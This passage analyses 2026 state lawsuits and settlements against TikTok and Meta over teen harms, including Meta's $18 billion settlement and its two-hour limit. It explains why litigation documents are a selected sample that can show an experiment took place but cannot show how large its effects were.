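No court had ruled on New York's allegations about TikTok's tests when the allegations became public in October 2026. A month earlier, TikTok had agreed to pay up to $300 million to settle a similar case brought by Alabama. Keller (2026) explains in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Alabama gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million only if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Because the total depends partly on other states' decisions, it can't serve as an estimate of harm.

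The states' case against Meta went further, and in June 2026 a federal judge refused Meta's request to decide it without a trial. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites internal messages in which employees called the products addictive. But a judge considering such a request must read the evidence in the other side's favour. The order means that a jury could reasonably have believed the states, and it does not decide whether the platforms are addictive.

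The court had also limited the states' unfairness claim to filters that alter people's appearance, tools for restricting time, and Instagram's multiple-accounts feature. A verdict on that claim would not have settled whether ranking by engagement harms users.

The trial began in August 2026 and ended within weeks, when Meta agreed to settle for up to $18 billion. There was no verdict and Meta did not admit wrongdoing, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that New Mexico had won its own trial against Meta earlier that year, and that individuals and school districts are still suing the company.

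Under the settlement, users under 18 get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend. They can also choose a chronological feed, but Meta can keep its personalised recommendations. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a time limit would cut off the longest sessions, which tend to contain the most unwanted items. The ranking could still favour whatever gets the most engagement within the two hours.

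### Why the documents are a selected sample

Plaintiffs' lawyers search company records for material that helps their case. A brief that describes 20 troubling experiments would read the same whether the company had run 100 experiments or 10,000. Meta and TikTok complain of cherry-picking, and they are right that such a brief can't show how common a practice is. They could address this problem by releasing more of the record, but they have often tried to keep it private. The judge in the states' case found that many requests to seal documents were too broad.

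Some documents became public by accident. Officials redacted Kentucky's allegations about the screen-time prompt so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text. A state judge then sealed the whole complaint.

The existing records are also selective. TikTok wrote its review of the backtest only after journalists asked about teenage safety. Leaks may discourage companies from recording or sharing such findings. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

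Companies tend to publish tests that ended well. This bias can't be relied on to cancel out the bias in court filings, because nobody outside the companies knows how strong either is. Internal documents are most useful for establishing that an experiment took place, what it measured and which objections staff raised at the time.

These sources are much less useful for estimating effects. TikTok's review examined one account because of what had happened to its owner, so it can't show what the protection did for users on average. The backtest could show this if TikTok kept suitable records of how often people with and without the protection searched for self-harm content or reported distressing videos. A court or regulator with access to those records could learn more about the protection by comparing the two groups than by reading internal messages.
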